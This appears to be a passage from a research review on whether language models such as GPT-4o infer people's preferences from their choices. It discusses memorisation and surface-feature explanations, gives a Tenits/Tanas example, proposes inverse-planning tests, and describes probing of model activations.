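GPT-4o's high agreement with the students could have come from counting features or from having read the published experiment. Liu and colleagues argue that memory couldn't have helped, because they split the ranking into pairs and shuffled the colours and the order of the bags. These changes make it hard to recall a specific answer, and the poor direct answers are also evidence against simple recall. But a model that had read about the experiment might have learned its principles, such as checking whether X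 is in every bag, and those would still apply after any shuffling.

Surface features are harder to rule out as an explanation. In 442 of the 1,081 pairs, one choice has X in every option and the other doesn't, so that one check is enough to judge the pair. GPT-4o could also make crude mistakes about choices. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), it learned that people had chosen 28 units of one fictional currency, Tenits, over 26 units of another, Tanas. In every query, it concluded that people preferred Tenits. The choice is evidence against a strong preference for Tanas, but someone with no preference would also take the larger amount.

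A good explanation of a choice doesn't prove that a language model inferred the chooser's preferences, either. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that language models reliably produce reasonable explanations of an observed choice, but notes that options can differ in thousands of ways, so many explanations may fit.

A better test would use pairs for which the accounts predict different answers. As shown earlier, no weighted sum of chosen candies, forgone candies and forgone options can match inverse planning on both Newtson's conflict and the comparison of {X,A} over {B,C,D} with {X} over {A}. A model that consistently gives inverse planning's answer to both isn't just adding up those three counts. The second pair is especially useful because the students narrowly favoured the other answer, so it can also help show whether a model's answers are closer to people's or to the theory's. New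 menus, such as bags that mix candies with shocks or two buses that differ only in colour, would reduce the role of memory. Asking for a predicted choice rate instead of an order would test strength directly.

Researchers can also fit rival theories to a model's answers one at a time. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* does this for models that act as teachers, comparing an inverse planning account of their decisions with several heuristics.

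Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the probable flight preferences from the model's internal activity. The classifiers succeeded from the middle layers onward, and were more accurate for the version trained on Bayesian recommendations. The researchers then transferred these internal beliefs into the version trained on true choices. Its recommendations moved closer to the Bayesian observer's but still matched them less well than the other version's did, so part of the difference lay in how each version used its beliefs.
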